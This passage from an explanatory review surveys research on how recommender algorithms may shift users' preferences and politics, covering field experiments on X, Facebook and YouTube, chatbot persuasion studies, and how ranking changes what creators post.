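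The mathematics can't determine which shifts are acceptable. Bob's numbers would be the same if a system led him from dreading exercise classes to loving them, but most people would feel differently about that influence. Carroll and colleagues show that retelling an example in this way can reverse people's intuitions without changing the formal model.

Their most cautious proposal, in the last row of the table, requires that every version of the person the system could bring about find the outcome at least as good as having no system. This avoids having to decide which version is right, but in Bob's case the system could do nothing, because the original Bob objects to any conspiracy theory. Carroll and colleagues think a result like this may be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system. For a feed that already has a billion users, "no system" is hard to define, because people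 would spend the time on something else that also influenced them.

### Do real feeds meet the conditions?

Platforms' own papers suggest that some large companies use reinforcement learning in their recommenders, but often in limited roles or over short horizons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls a 2019 YouTube system the clearest public case of a formal reinforcement-learning result in a mature product. The system affected which videos entered the ranking process but did not determine the final page, and YouTube judged it by time spent watching.

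Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily involve looking ahead. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, trains one of its recommenders. The model proposes 512 videos for each user in a sample, and a second model scores each video by how well it matches what that user is likely to watch, like and so on. Each score covers a single video and includes no term for what the user will want next week. A system like this would choose item X in the example above.

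Some recommenders are built to maximise reward over longer periods. *RecoMind* (2025) reports a test on 40 million users of a video platform. With a recommender that maximised reward over a whole session instead of one step, people watched 8.85 per cent more videos and had 15.81 per cent more watches of at least ten seconds. A session is long enough for the three-stage strategy in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, but probably too short for most lasting changes in taste. Kuaishou has built a system to maximise the lifelong value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that this system increased weekly retention, the share of users who come back, by 0.021 per cent.

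The most detailed account of retention as a goal comes from Pinterest, where people browse and save images called pins. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) define the ideal recommender as one that maximises users' future returns to the site. Returns are too rare and too delayed to train on directly, so the team looked for behaviour that predicted them. Among people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, they looked for early signs that someone would be active on at least three days in each of the next two. Saving pins and following long chains of related pins ("rabbit holes" in the paper) were among the best signs. Pinterest then trained its ranking models to predict some of these signs, and raised the scores of pins likely to lead to them.

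Engineers can make a short-sighted model act as if it had a longer horizon. If they give item Y a bonus of more than 0.1 because people who click it tend to come back, even a model that optimises over one week will choose it.

Pinterest also rewards the discovery of new interests. When someone engages with a pin unlike anything in their known interests, the training process gives that example double weight. In a live test, the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18 per cent. Wang and colleagues argue that retention depends partly on helping people find new uses for the site, so the company is deliberately trying to broaden users' tastes to bring them back. Many users would probably welcome this shift.

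Selection by experiment is the condition that platforms meet most clearly. Wang and colleagues tuned the weights of the new predictions outside the ranking model, looking for values that improved retention without reducing immediate engagement. They also penalised pins that people opened and abandoned within a second. The first version improved overall results for the home feed, but longer measurement showed that less active users were using the site less. The team changed the cut-off for those users, ran a month-long test and got better results. The people and the tuning software together formed an outer loop that selected for long-run behaviour. (Whether such a loop makes the whole arrangement an agent is a separate question.)

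*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month Pinterest experiment, with about 12 million users in each group, that aimed to get people to return to their saved pins. *SWIM* (2026) reports a seven-day test at Kuaishou that increased time in the app by 0.351 per cent and a seven-day retention measure by 0.048 per cent. Kuaishou's feed has more than 400 million daily users, who average over two hours each, so the gain in time would be about 25 seconds per person per day, or 2.8 million hours a day across all users. A week-long test can select only for shifts in users that start to improve its metrics within a week, but a company that runs one test after another can still accumulate such shifts.

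None of these results shows that a recommender changed anyone's tastes in order to do better. People might come back because the feed matches their existing interests more closely or wastes less of their time. Even Pinterest's increase in varied interests might mean only that people clicked on the new material while it was in front of them. A recommender can have an incentive to change its users' tastes without actually changing them, and in 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence on preferences happens in practice.

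A platform could find out more by adding a stage to its usual tests. After two groups had used different recommenders for several weeks, it would show both the same unpersonalised feed, because personalisation would carry over what each recommender had learned. Any remaining difference in what people clicked would come from the people themselves. The platform could also ask both groups about their interests and opinions before and after the test.

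## What field experiments on feeds have found

Few platforms have published a test like that one, but researchers have run simpler trials in which they change people's feeds at random and then ask about their politics. The most informative so far took place on X in the summer of 2023. Users could choose between the algorithmic "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed, which showed only posts from accounts they followed, newest first.

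### Switching X's algorithm on and off

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) worked without X's involvement. They recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov and randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. They paid participants $2.50 to keep to the assigned feed and return for a second survey. The main sample is the 4,965 people who returned, about 85 per cent of whom said they had kept to the feed always or most of the time.

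Before the experiment, 76 per cent of participants used X's default algorithmic feed and 24 per cent used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others, and each group had a comparison group that stayed on its original feed.

| After seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
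|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on changed the figure in every row by roughly 4 to 7 points. Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, which the algorithm shifted 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of that size moves someone from the middle to about the 55th percentile.

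Switching the algorithm off moved the same index by 0.02, which could easily be due to chance. This estimate is fairly precise because that half of the experiment had three times as many people. The published figures imply an interval from about −0.03 to 0.06, so a reversal as large as the original shift is very unlikely.

Neither switch had a detectable effect on a combined measure of party loyalty and affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that opinions on current issues shift quickly, while political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to change. The change in opinions seemed to come mostly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to confirm this.

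To find out why switching on and switching off had such different results, Gauthier and colleagues asked some participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts were about 20 per cent more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3 per cent more common. Posts by political activists were 27 per cent more common in the algorithmic feed, while posts by news organisations were 58 per cent less common.

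People who saw more activists began to follow some of them. Those who switched the algorithm on ended up following more conservative activists than those who stayed on the chronological feed, while the number of liberal accounts they followed did not measurably change. Followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so users continue to see them after turning the algorithm off. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

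This explanation is plausible, but it is based on less data than the main result. Only 2,387 participants let the researchers look up whom they followed, and only 599 ran the extension at the end. The asymmetry could also exist because people who started on the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it, and they may react differently to an algorithm from people who never touched the setting. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, race and similar traits, but they could not adjust for personality. A better test would put chronological users on the algorithmic feed for seven weeks, then switch a random half of them back.

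The conservative direction of the shift may be particular to X in 2023. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm promoted engaging content, which happened to lean conservative on X at the time, and that ranking for engagement could favour other politics elsewhere.

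### The null result on Facebook and Instagram

Before the X experiment, the best evidence suggested that feed algorithms did not change users' political attitudes. Around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and other academics worked with Meta to move a random group of consenting users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. More than 20,000 people took part on each of Facebook and Instagram. Those with chronological feeds used the platforms less and saw a noticeably different mix of political posts. But the results, published in 2023, showed no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

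Many commentators took this result to mean that feed ranking was not to blame. Reason's *Our News Feeds Ourselves* (2023) contrasted it with the advice of Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who had urged platforms to return from engagement-based ranking to chronological order. The result is evidence against that remedy, at least as a quick fix for polarisation.

The Meta trial is weaker evidence that the algorithm had never influenced anyone, because it only switched the algorithm off for people who had already spent years choosing friends and pages with it on. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect when they switched X's algorithm off, which is the only comparison the two experiments share. They also point to trials in which people left Facebook altogether, and so lost the accounts they followed as well as the ranking. Deactivation in 2018 reduced political polarisation.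 Deactivation during the 2020 election seemed to reduce support for Trump, though the estimate missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

A dispute about the Meta trial began in 2024, when Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook had temporarily changed its algorithm in the middle of the trial. Facebook made these emergency changes after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The changes systematically reduced misinformation in people's feeds, and the 2023 article did not account for them.

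The criticism matters most for the trial's findings about content. Guess and his co-authors had reported that people saw more material from untrustworthy sources on the chronological feed than on the algorithmic one, which makes the algorithm appear to limit such material. If Facebook had temporarily strengthened its safeguards, the comparison may not hold in an ordinary month. The implications for the null result on attitudes are less clear, since the emergency changes could have made the two feeds more or less alike than usual. Anthony Paik, one of the critics, told Courthouse News that companies can evidently reduce misinformation by changing their algorithms, but may have no financial reason to do so.

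### Moving hostile posts up or down

Replacing a whole feed changes many things at once, and some of their effects may cancel out. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one kind of post. They wrote a browser extension that intercepted a participant's "For You" feed on X and sent it to a language model. The model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence or opposition to cooperation between parties. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile. Before the researchers changed the feeds, about 11 per cent of the posts in them were hostile by this standard.

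The trial ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. For the first three days, everyone had their normal feed. For the next seven, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for one group, which cut exposure to them by 91 per cent compared with a control group. In a parallel experiment, it added an average of about eleven hostile posts a day, which raised exposure by 23 per cent.

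Participants then rated their feelings towards people in the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare the effect of this week-long treatment with about three years of the long-run rise in hostility between American parties. But the intervals are wide. The interval for the first group runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

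Small surveys inside the feed also showed anger falling by about 5 points out of 100 in one experiment and rising by about 5 in the other. In the survey after the trial, the researchers could no longer detect the difference in emotions. They could still detect the difference in warmth towards the other party, but they measured it only a day after the trial ended. They also ran the trial in an election season and included only people whose feeds were at least 5 per cent political, so the effect on a typical user at other times might well be smaller.

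Three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, and the researchers found no significant difference in time spent, likes or reposts. They conclude that a platform could demote hostile posts with little effect on users' experience or engagement. That may be right, but the trial is much too small to establish it. Kuaishou reported changes in use of a fraction of 1 per cent in the tests described in the last section, and detecting changes that small takes far more than this trial's 1,256 participants.

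Gauthier and colleagues found in their 2023 trial that X's existing algorithm had no effect on affective polarisation. This does not contradict the result from Piccardi and colleagues, because they measured what a change in ranking could do when someone aimed it at one outcome, which is close to the idea of performative power.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments testing YouTube's reputation for drawing viewers into ever more extreme videos. The researchers built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos and recommendations from the platform. Across the four experiments, 8,883 people watched videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

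In the first three experiments, each person started with one video and then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five in total. For some people, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while others got an even split. The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" idea by showing people a fixed series of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

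The slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but had no detectable effect on their views of the policy, hostility towards the other party or trust in the media. The starting video did shift the attitudes of moderates, so the surveys could detect some change.

Liu and colleagues say their evidence doesn't fit the popular story of YouTube radicalising its users en masse, and they claim no more than that. Sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and the treatment in the first three experiments was quite mild, amounting to one extra video out of four from the viewer's side. Still, nearly 9,000 people showed no sign of radicalisation, which is evidence against the belief that a single evening of recommendations turns ordinary viewers into extremists.

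### What engagement ranking adds to a feed

Other researchers have compared the contents of feeds without trying to change anyone's politics. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten posts in each of 806 Twitter users' algorithmic feeds in February 2023, along with the ten newest posts from accounts that user followed. They showed each user both sets in a random order and asked about every post.

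The posts the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the newest posts (by 0.47 standard deviations), and the gap was larger among political posts (0.75). They also contained more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24) and left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17). These are reactions to single posts moments after reading them, so they are little evidence of lasting changes in anyone's attitudes.

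When asked whether they wanted to see each kind of post on Twitter, people rated the algorithm's choices only slightly higher overall than the chronological set (0.06), and they rated its political choices lower than the chronological set's political posts (0.18). Milli and colleagues then reordered the same twenty or so posts by these ratings. The reordered feed was less angry and less partisan, mainly because people had given low ratings to posts from their opponents and attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed built from stated wishes might therefore be calmer but more one-sided, though twenty posts is a small pool to test this on.

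Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked a broader version of this question in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, which compared 715 US users' feeds with their values. This comparison started the argument over replies described in the first section. The researchers collected the feeds in September and October 2024 and used a language model to label the values each post expressed, from a standard list of 19 that includes tradition, caring and social order. They then looked at which posts from followed accounts the algorithm tended to promote.

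The researchers measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order, −1 if they are in opposite orders, and 0 if they are unrelated. The posts available from followed accounts agreed moderately with people's own values (0.30), but the values the algorithm promoted were slightly opposed to them (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was just above zero.

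Replies are the suspected cause because people's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, while Democrats' replies ran slightly against theirs. But the data on engagement with labelled posts cover only 961 actions by 149 people. If the reported 6.8 per cent of those were replies, the evidence comes from about 65 replies. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein stresses that the study was observational and says the gap between the parties could also arise because X has more right-wing content overall. The researchers call for an experiment to test the mechanism.

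### Feeds compared with outright persuasion

The influence of feeds, which don't argue with users, can be compared with that of software that does. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot. A third group also had an ordinary chatbot, but at the end they had a single conversation in which it openly tried to change their minds.

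Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

Chatbots were already known to persuade well when people sit down to talk with them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) randomly matched people with AI or human persuaders for conversations about British policy that typically lasted 14 minutes. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, the AI systems moved views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers. Tadepalli nevertheless argues that there is no sign of such persuasion outside studies. One reason, according to Velez and colleagues, is that chatbots cannot make anyone sit through an argument, so experiments that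 assign people to talk with one probably overstate the danger to democracies.

The effect of X's algorithm, 0.12 standard deviations over seven weeks, falls between those of the covert chatbot and the open conversation. The comparison is loose because the X figure combines many political questions, while the other two concern a single policy. Still, there is good reason to expect a feed to have a larger effect than a covert chatbot. The chatbot could argue only when a user raised the subject, and many users may rarely have mentioned economic policy in eight weeks. A feed shows people political posts they didn't ask for, many times a day, and those posts are often written to persuade.

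The average effect also depends on how many people are reached. If an open conversation moves people by 21 points and one person in 21 has it, the average rises by 1 point, as much as covert argument raised it by reaching everyone.

### How much comes down to users' own choices

Sceptics about platform effects hold that people mostly see what they have chosen to see. Liu and colleagues review much of the evidence for this view. Web browsing records show that people often reach political videos on YouTube through links on other sites, not through recommendations. Viewers of extreme channels tend to be subscribers already and to hold views that match the content. When researchers gave automated accounts the viewing history of real users with extreme tastes and then had them watch moderate videos, YouTube's recommendations soon became moderate too. Personalisation explains some, but not most,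 of the like-minded material in people's Facebook feeds.

If this is right, removing a platform's algorithm should have little effect on most people's political attitudes. The Meta trial fits that prediction, and so does the half of the X trial in which people switched the algorithm off. But in both cases the mix of posts people saw changed, so the algorithm had been responsible for part of that mix. The sceptics also fairly criticise older research that blamed algorithms for angry feeds without checking whether users had followed angry accounts.

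Milli and colleagues compared the posts the algorithm selected with other posts from accounts the same person followed. The algorithm's selections were angrier, and people said they would have preferred the other political posts. The extra anger is hard to attribute to users' deliberate choice, unless they misreport what they want.

A larger problem for the sceptics is that the ranking partly shapes whom people choose to follow. Suppose 90 of every 100 political posts that someone sees come from accounts they follow, and they discovered the accounts behind 30 of those posts through the algorithm. The algorithm then contributed to those 30 posts, as well as to the 10 from accounts they do not follow. A sceptic would attribute all 90 to the user's choice, but a list of followed accounts does not show how the user found each one.

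Random assignment can separate an algorithm's effect from users' prior tastes. In the X trial, participants freely chose whether to follow activists, and more chose to in the group with the algorithm switched on. Because chance decided who was in that group, prior tastes cannot account for the difference. The algorithm had its effect through users' choices, so evidence that people choose most of what they see does not show that the effect is small.

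Sceptics still have good reason to doubt claims about radicalisation. None of these trials found that recommendations turned large numbers of ordinary people into extremists. The strongest political effect was a shift of a few points in views on current issues, and party loyalties did not change.

### What a trial on individual users cannot see

A severe effect on a few people may not show up in an average over a few thousand. If recommendations moved one viewer in 1,000 by two standard deviations and left the rest alone, the average would move by 0.002 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about four million people in each group. Liu and colleagues accept that their design cannot rule out harm to small, vulnerable groups. Volunteers who agree to install a browser extension also may not include many such people.

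The trials were also short, lasting from half an hour to three months, while people spend years on these platforms. Effects could build up or wear off over a longer period. In the X trial, people who had switched the algorithm on gave much the same answers after seven weeks as people who had been using it all along. This hints that the influence does not keep growing year after year, but the evidence is weak because the two groups had chosen different feeds to begin with and differed in age, race and education.

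The hardest effects to detect are those that pass from one user to another, which statisticians call interference. A trial compares people whose feeds the researchers changed with people whose feeds they left alone, and it assumes that the change in one person's feed has no bearing on anybody else. A simple formula shows what goes wrong if that is false. Let d be the effect of a person's own feed, and s the effect of living among other people who all have the algorithmic feed:

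change in attitude = d × (1 if own feed is algorithmic, 0 if not) + s × (share of other people with algorithmic feeds)

A trial with a few thousand participants has almost no effect on the share of other people with algorithmic feeds. The second term is therefore the same for both groups and cancels out when they are compared, so the trial measures only d. Switching the algorithm on for a whole country would change attitudes by d + s. If d is 2 points and s is 3, the trial measures 2, but the total effect is 5. If s is −2, perhaps because opponents see what is happening and campaign harder, the trial still measures 2, but the total effect is zero.

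There are good reasons to think s is not zero. Most of the estimated effect of Facebook's 2010 turnout message came through friends. People who changed their views on Ukraine because of their feed presumably discussed them with others, including some in the control group. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, notes in the comments collected by Science Media Centre Spain that journalists and politicians have a large presence on X and carry what they find there into newspapers and other networks. This could affect people who have never opened the app, and a survey of its users would not measure that effect.

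Researchers could estimate s by randomising whole groups, for example by giving everyone in some cities one feed and everyone in other cities another. Such a trial needs a platform's cooperation. It is also less precise than its number of users suggests, because a trial in a hundred cities is closer to one with a hundred participants than to one with millions, and because people have friends in other cities.

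Even that design would not isolate one part of a city from what the rest of the world posts. Milli and colleagues say this limits both their own audit and the Meta trial. If people have learned to write what the algorithm rewards, their posts also appear in chronological feeds, so the baseline in all these comparisons already includes some of the algorithm's influence.

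## How ranking changes what gets produced

Posts written to suit a ranking algorithm also appear in chronological feeds, so trials on viewers miss part of the algorithm's influence. In the commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that researchers should study the supply of posts as well as persuasion. The commentary describes engagement ranking as a "selection environment". Ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and what is available to everyone gradually changes. If so, ranking could seriously harm the supply of information even if results on short-term persuasion are mixed.

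### From a ranking formula to different posts

Ranking affects the reward for posting, because it affects how many people see a post and can therefore like it, share it or click on the adverts beside it. A hobbyist may only want attention, but publishers earn money from readers and political parties hope to win votes.

Some creators notice which posts do well and make more like them. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of musicians who changed the length and structure of their songs to suit Spotify's algorithm and payment rules.

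The mix of posts can also change without any creator changing style. Suppose 20 angry creators and 80 calm ones each post once a day, so 20 per cent of posts are angry. If half of the calm creators quit because few people see their posts, the angry share rises to 33 per cent. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models such exits on a platform that uses exposure to reward effort. Only creators above a certain threshold can continue, and the threshold is higher when the platform lacks information that its users have. Niche subjects are affected most, and some could disappear.

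Newcomers then take the surviving posts as a guide to what is normal, so a style can spread among people who have never thought about the algorithm.

A new reward may affect the form of posts more than their subject. In May 2023 TikTok began paying eligible creators for videos longer than a minute. *Conspiracy theories and where to find them on TikTok* (2024) compares random samples of videos from before and after, and attributes a platform-wide change in behaviour to the programme, but the share of videos about conspiracies stayed stable. This was a change in pay, though, and creators can read a payment rule but have to guess at most ranking formulas.

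### When creators converge and when they specialise

People often assume that ranking makes everything alike. Models of competition between creators show that it can also do the opposite.

Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, study what they call an exposure game. A recommender scores every post for every user, and each creator tries to win as much exposure as possible. The chance that a user sees a particular post is

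e^(score ÷ τ) ÷ (the sum of e^(score ÷ τ) over all competing posts)

The temperature, τ, controls how evenly the recommender spreads exposure. When τ is close to zero, the highest-scoring post gets nearly all of it. A higher τ can represent exploration.

Suppose four creators compete for an audience that is half cooks and half gamers. A cooking video scores 1 with cooks and 0 with gamers, while a video that mixes cooking and gaming scores 0.7 with both. If all four creators make mixed videos, each gets 25 per cent of the exposure. The table shows what happens to one creator who switches to pure cooking.

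| Temperature | Share of cooks' exposure | Share of gamers' exposure | Share of all exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87% | less than 0.1% | 44% |
| 1 | 31% | 14% | 23% |

Switching gains a creator exposure at the lower temperature, so the creators have a reason to specialise. At the higher temperature it loses them exposure, and all four keep making the same mixed video. Hron and colleagues proved that, at high enough temperatures, creators gain almost nothing by leaving the content that suits the average user. They found the same clustering in simulations of creators using recommenders trained on real film ratings and music listening. An engineer who adds exploration to help niche creators could therefore discourage niche work.

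Jagadeesan and colleagues leave out exploration and look at production costs. In their model, doubling the quality of a work multiplies its cost by 2^β. If two audiences have entirely separate tastes, a work that pleases both costs 2^(β/2) times as much as one that pleases a single audience equally well. It also reaches twice as many people, so it is worth making if 2^(β/2) is at most 2, which means β is at most 2. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that the market changes at exactly β = 2. Up to that value, everyone making the same kind of content is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing alone. Above it, creators specialise, and they can make a profit because they no longer all compete directly.

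Both models assume that creators know how the recommender will treat their work, but few do. Hron and colleagues warn against treating the predictions as definitive, but suggest that platforms use such models to check for bad incentives before releasing a new algorithm.

### Learning from likes

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues tested whether people learn from the rewards they get. They collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people and trained a classifier to detect moral outrage in them. When someone received twice as many likes and shares as usual for outrage, they expressed 2 to 3 per cent more of it on the next day they tweeted. If a million people each wrote one outraged tweet a day and the feedback doubled for all of them, an effect of that size would add 20,000 to 30,000 outraged tweets.

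This is a correlation, although Brady and colleagues adjusted for how much people tweeted and how outraged they had been in the past week. They also ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from an invented network, then chose 30 times whether to "post" an outraged tweet or a neutral one, with an incentive to collect likes. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes, and participants chose them more and more often.

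Participants' first choices, made before they had received any likes, tended to match the tweets they had just scrolled through. People who had seen mostly outrage usually picked an outraged tweet, and those who had seen only neutral tweets usually picked a neutral one. In the second experiment, neutral tweets earned more likes in the neutral network, and people there learned to post those instead, so likes can encourage neutral posts as well as outraged ones.

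The two experiments show that feedback can change what people choose to post, at least when they are trying to collect likes, but neither included a ranking algorithm. Brady and colleagues argue that algorithms affect what people learn from feedback by determining how many people see a post, but a post can also get likes simply because the poster's followers enjoy outrage.

Other work supports the idea that feedback affects what people post and when. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* describes an experiment in which changing the rate of rewards altered how soon people posted again. Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From likes to trusts*, argue that people form a habit of sharing attention-grabbing posts, whether or not the posts are accurate. They report that feedback about trust reduced misinformation in their studies while maintaining engagement.

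*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports less clear results from an experiment on a working platform, in which researchers randomised the content of some users' feeds. Toxic users shared fewer toxic posts, but they may just have seen fewer of them or lost interest in the platform. Users with randomised feeds also shared a higher proportion of the toxic posts they saw, so some of the demand for those posts remained after the ranking changed.

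### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Facebook redesigned its News Feed to encourage "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the aim was to improve users' well-being. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, shows that staff were also worried about a fall in comments and shares.

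Facebook's points system gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a plain reshare, and 30 for a significant comment. A recipe with 100 likes would earn 100 points, while a provocative post with 20 likes and 10 significant comments would earn 320.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. One BuzzFeed list about white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its articles on animals and self-care struggled. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

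Political parties described similar pressure. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80 per cent. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform, which, if true, means the ranking also affected voters who had never used Facebook.

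A Washington Post article republished in Stars and Stripes (2021) describes a Facebook team's research trip to Europe, where politicians said the change had altered politics "for the worse". The article draws on an internal document from April 2019, the same month as the report with the Polish estimate, so the two newspapers may well have relied on the same interviews.

This is good evidence that some publishers and parties believed they were adapting to the algorithm, but weaker evidence of how much they changed. The Polish figure is one unnamed party's estimate of its own behaviour, and it is easier for a party to blame Facebook than to admit that it likes negative campaigning. BuzzFeed had lost 13 per cent of its traffic in the first half of 2018, so it had a reason to complain. But Facebook's data scientists also concluded that the change was unhealthy for politics and news. Facebook's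 spokesman replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which is surely right but doesn't address whether the change made parties' posts nastier.

The change also had benefits. An internal memo reported that posts from close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than posts from distant acquaintances.

Numbers from outside the company are hard to interpret. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 per cent over 15 months, but those months followed violent clashes over Catalan independence. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of American party pages in which the shift came towards the end of 2018. The parties may have taken most of a year to adapt, but the country also held congressional elections that November. The researchers said they could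 not identify the cause without seeing the algorithm.

Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, provide the best evidence on the supply of posts. They asked 1,115 Americans which public pages and groups they followed, then collected 193 million posts from a sample of them, covering 2012 to 2023. They used earlier trends to predict what would have happened without each change in ranking. In the first year after the 2018 change, the political share of posts was 15.5 per cent higher than predicted, but the number of political posts hardly changed.

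If the predicted share was 18 per cent, the average for the whole period, the actual share was about 21 per cent. With the number of political posts constant, pages must have published about 16 per cent fewer non-political posts than predicted. Zaman and colleagues counted what pages published, whether or not Facebook showed it to anyone, so their suggestion that Facebook had filtered dull posts out of people's feeds does not seem to explain the drop. It seems more likely that non-political pages posted less once their audience shrank, like the calm creators who gave up in the earlier example.

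These data do not support the idea that publishers put many more political posts on Facebook in 2018. Publishers might have made their political posts angrier, but the count would not show this because it covers only subject, not tone.

Facebook's next big change, which began to reduce the visibility of political and civic posts in early 2021, produced a much smaller response. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) indicates that Facebook's changes in this period did make news less visible, but Zaman and colleagues estimate that the number of political posts fell by only about half a per cent. Parties and campaigners may keep posting about politics whatever the reward, while a gardening page can more easily stop. Zaman and colleagues warn that all their estimates are rough because of elections, the pandemic and the overlap between changes.

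### AI writers and AI rankers

Creators can now use language models to tailor their writing to a ranking algorithm, which may itself be a language model. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated this over 20 rounds with six kinds of text, including product pages, news and general web pages. In each round, one AI model ranked the documents, and simple software picked out the five features that best distinguished the top tenth. A second model then rewrote about 29 per cent of the others to match. A third model judged quality every five rounds.

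A document's resemblance to the winners came to predict its quality less well in all six cases. For web pages, the correlation fell from 0.20 to 0.10. Gao and colleagues also had the model rewrite three kinds of text towards randomly chosen features. The correlation then fell much less, or not at all, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the result. But average quality barely changed in several cases, and the documents became hardly any more alike. Because the simulation forces writers to chase the ranking, it can show the effects of doing so but not how common it is.

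El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write social media posts that an audience of AI characters would prefer. Both models' posts became more popular. After one kind of training, the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent for Qwen but fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent for Llama. Competing for attention can therefore make posts less truthful, but it doesn't always. Real readers might also reward different things than the AI characters did.

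### Ranking, demand or competition?

The evidence is weakest on whether ranking changes what people produce. Experiments show that people respond to likes, and internal documents show that publishers and political parties thought they were responding to an algorithm. But nobody has randomly assigned ranking formulas to comparable groups of creators and measured what they produced over the following months.

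Other explanations fit much of the same evidence. Audiences may have wanted angrier politics, in which case parties would have supplied it in speeches and leaflets as well as on Facebook. Outlets competing for limited advertising have a reason to sensationalise however a feed ranks posts. Ranking may also have strengthened both pressures, so it would be useful to estimate how much it added.

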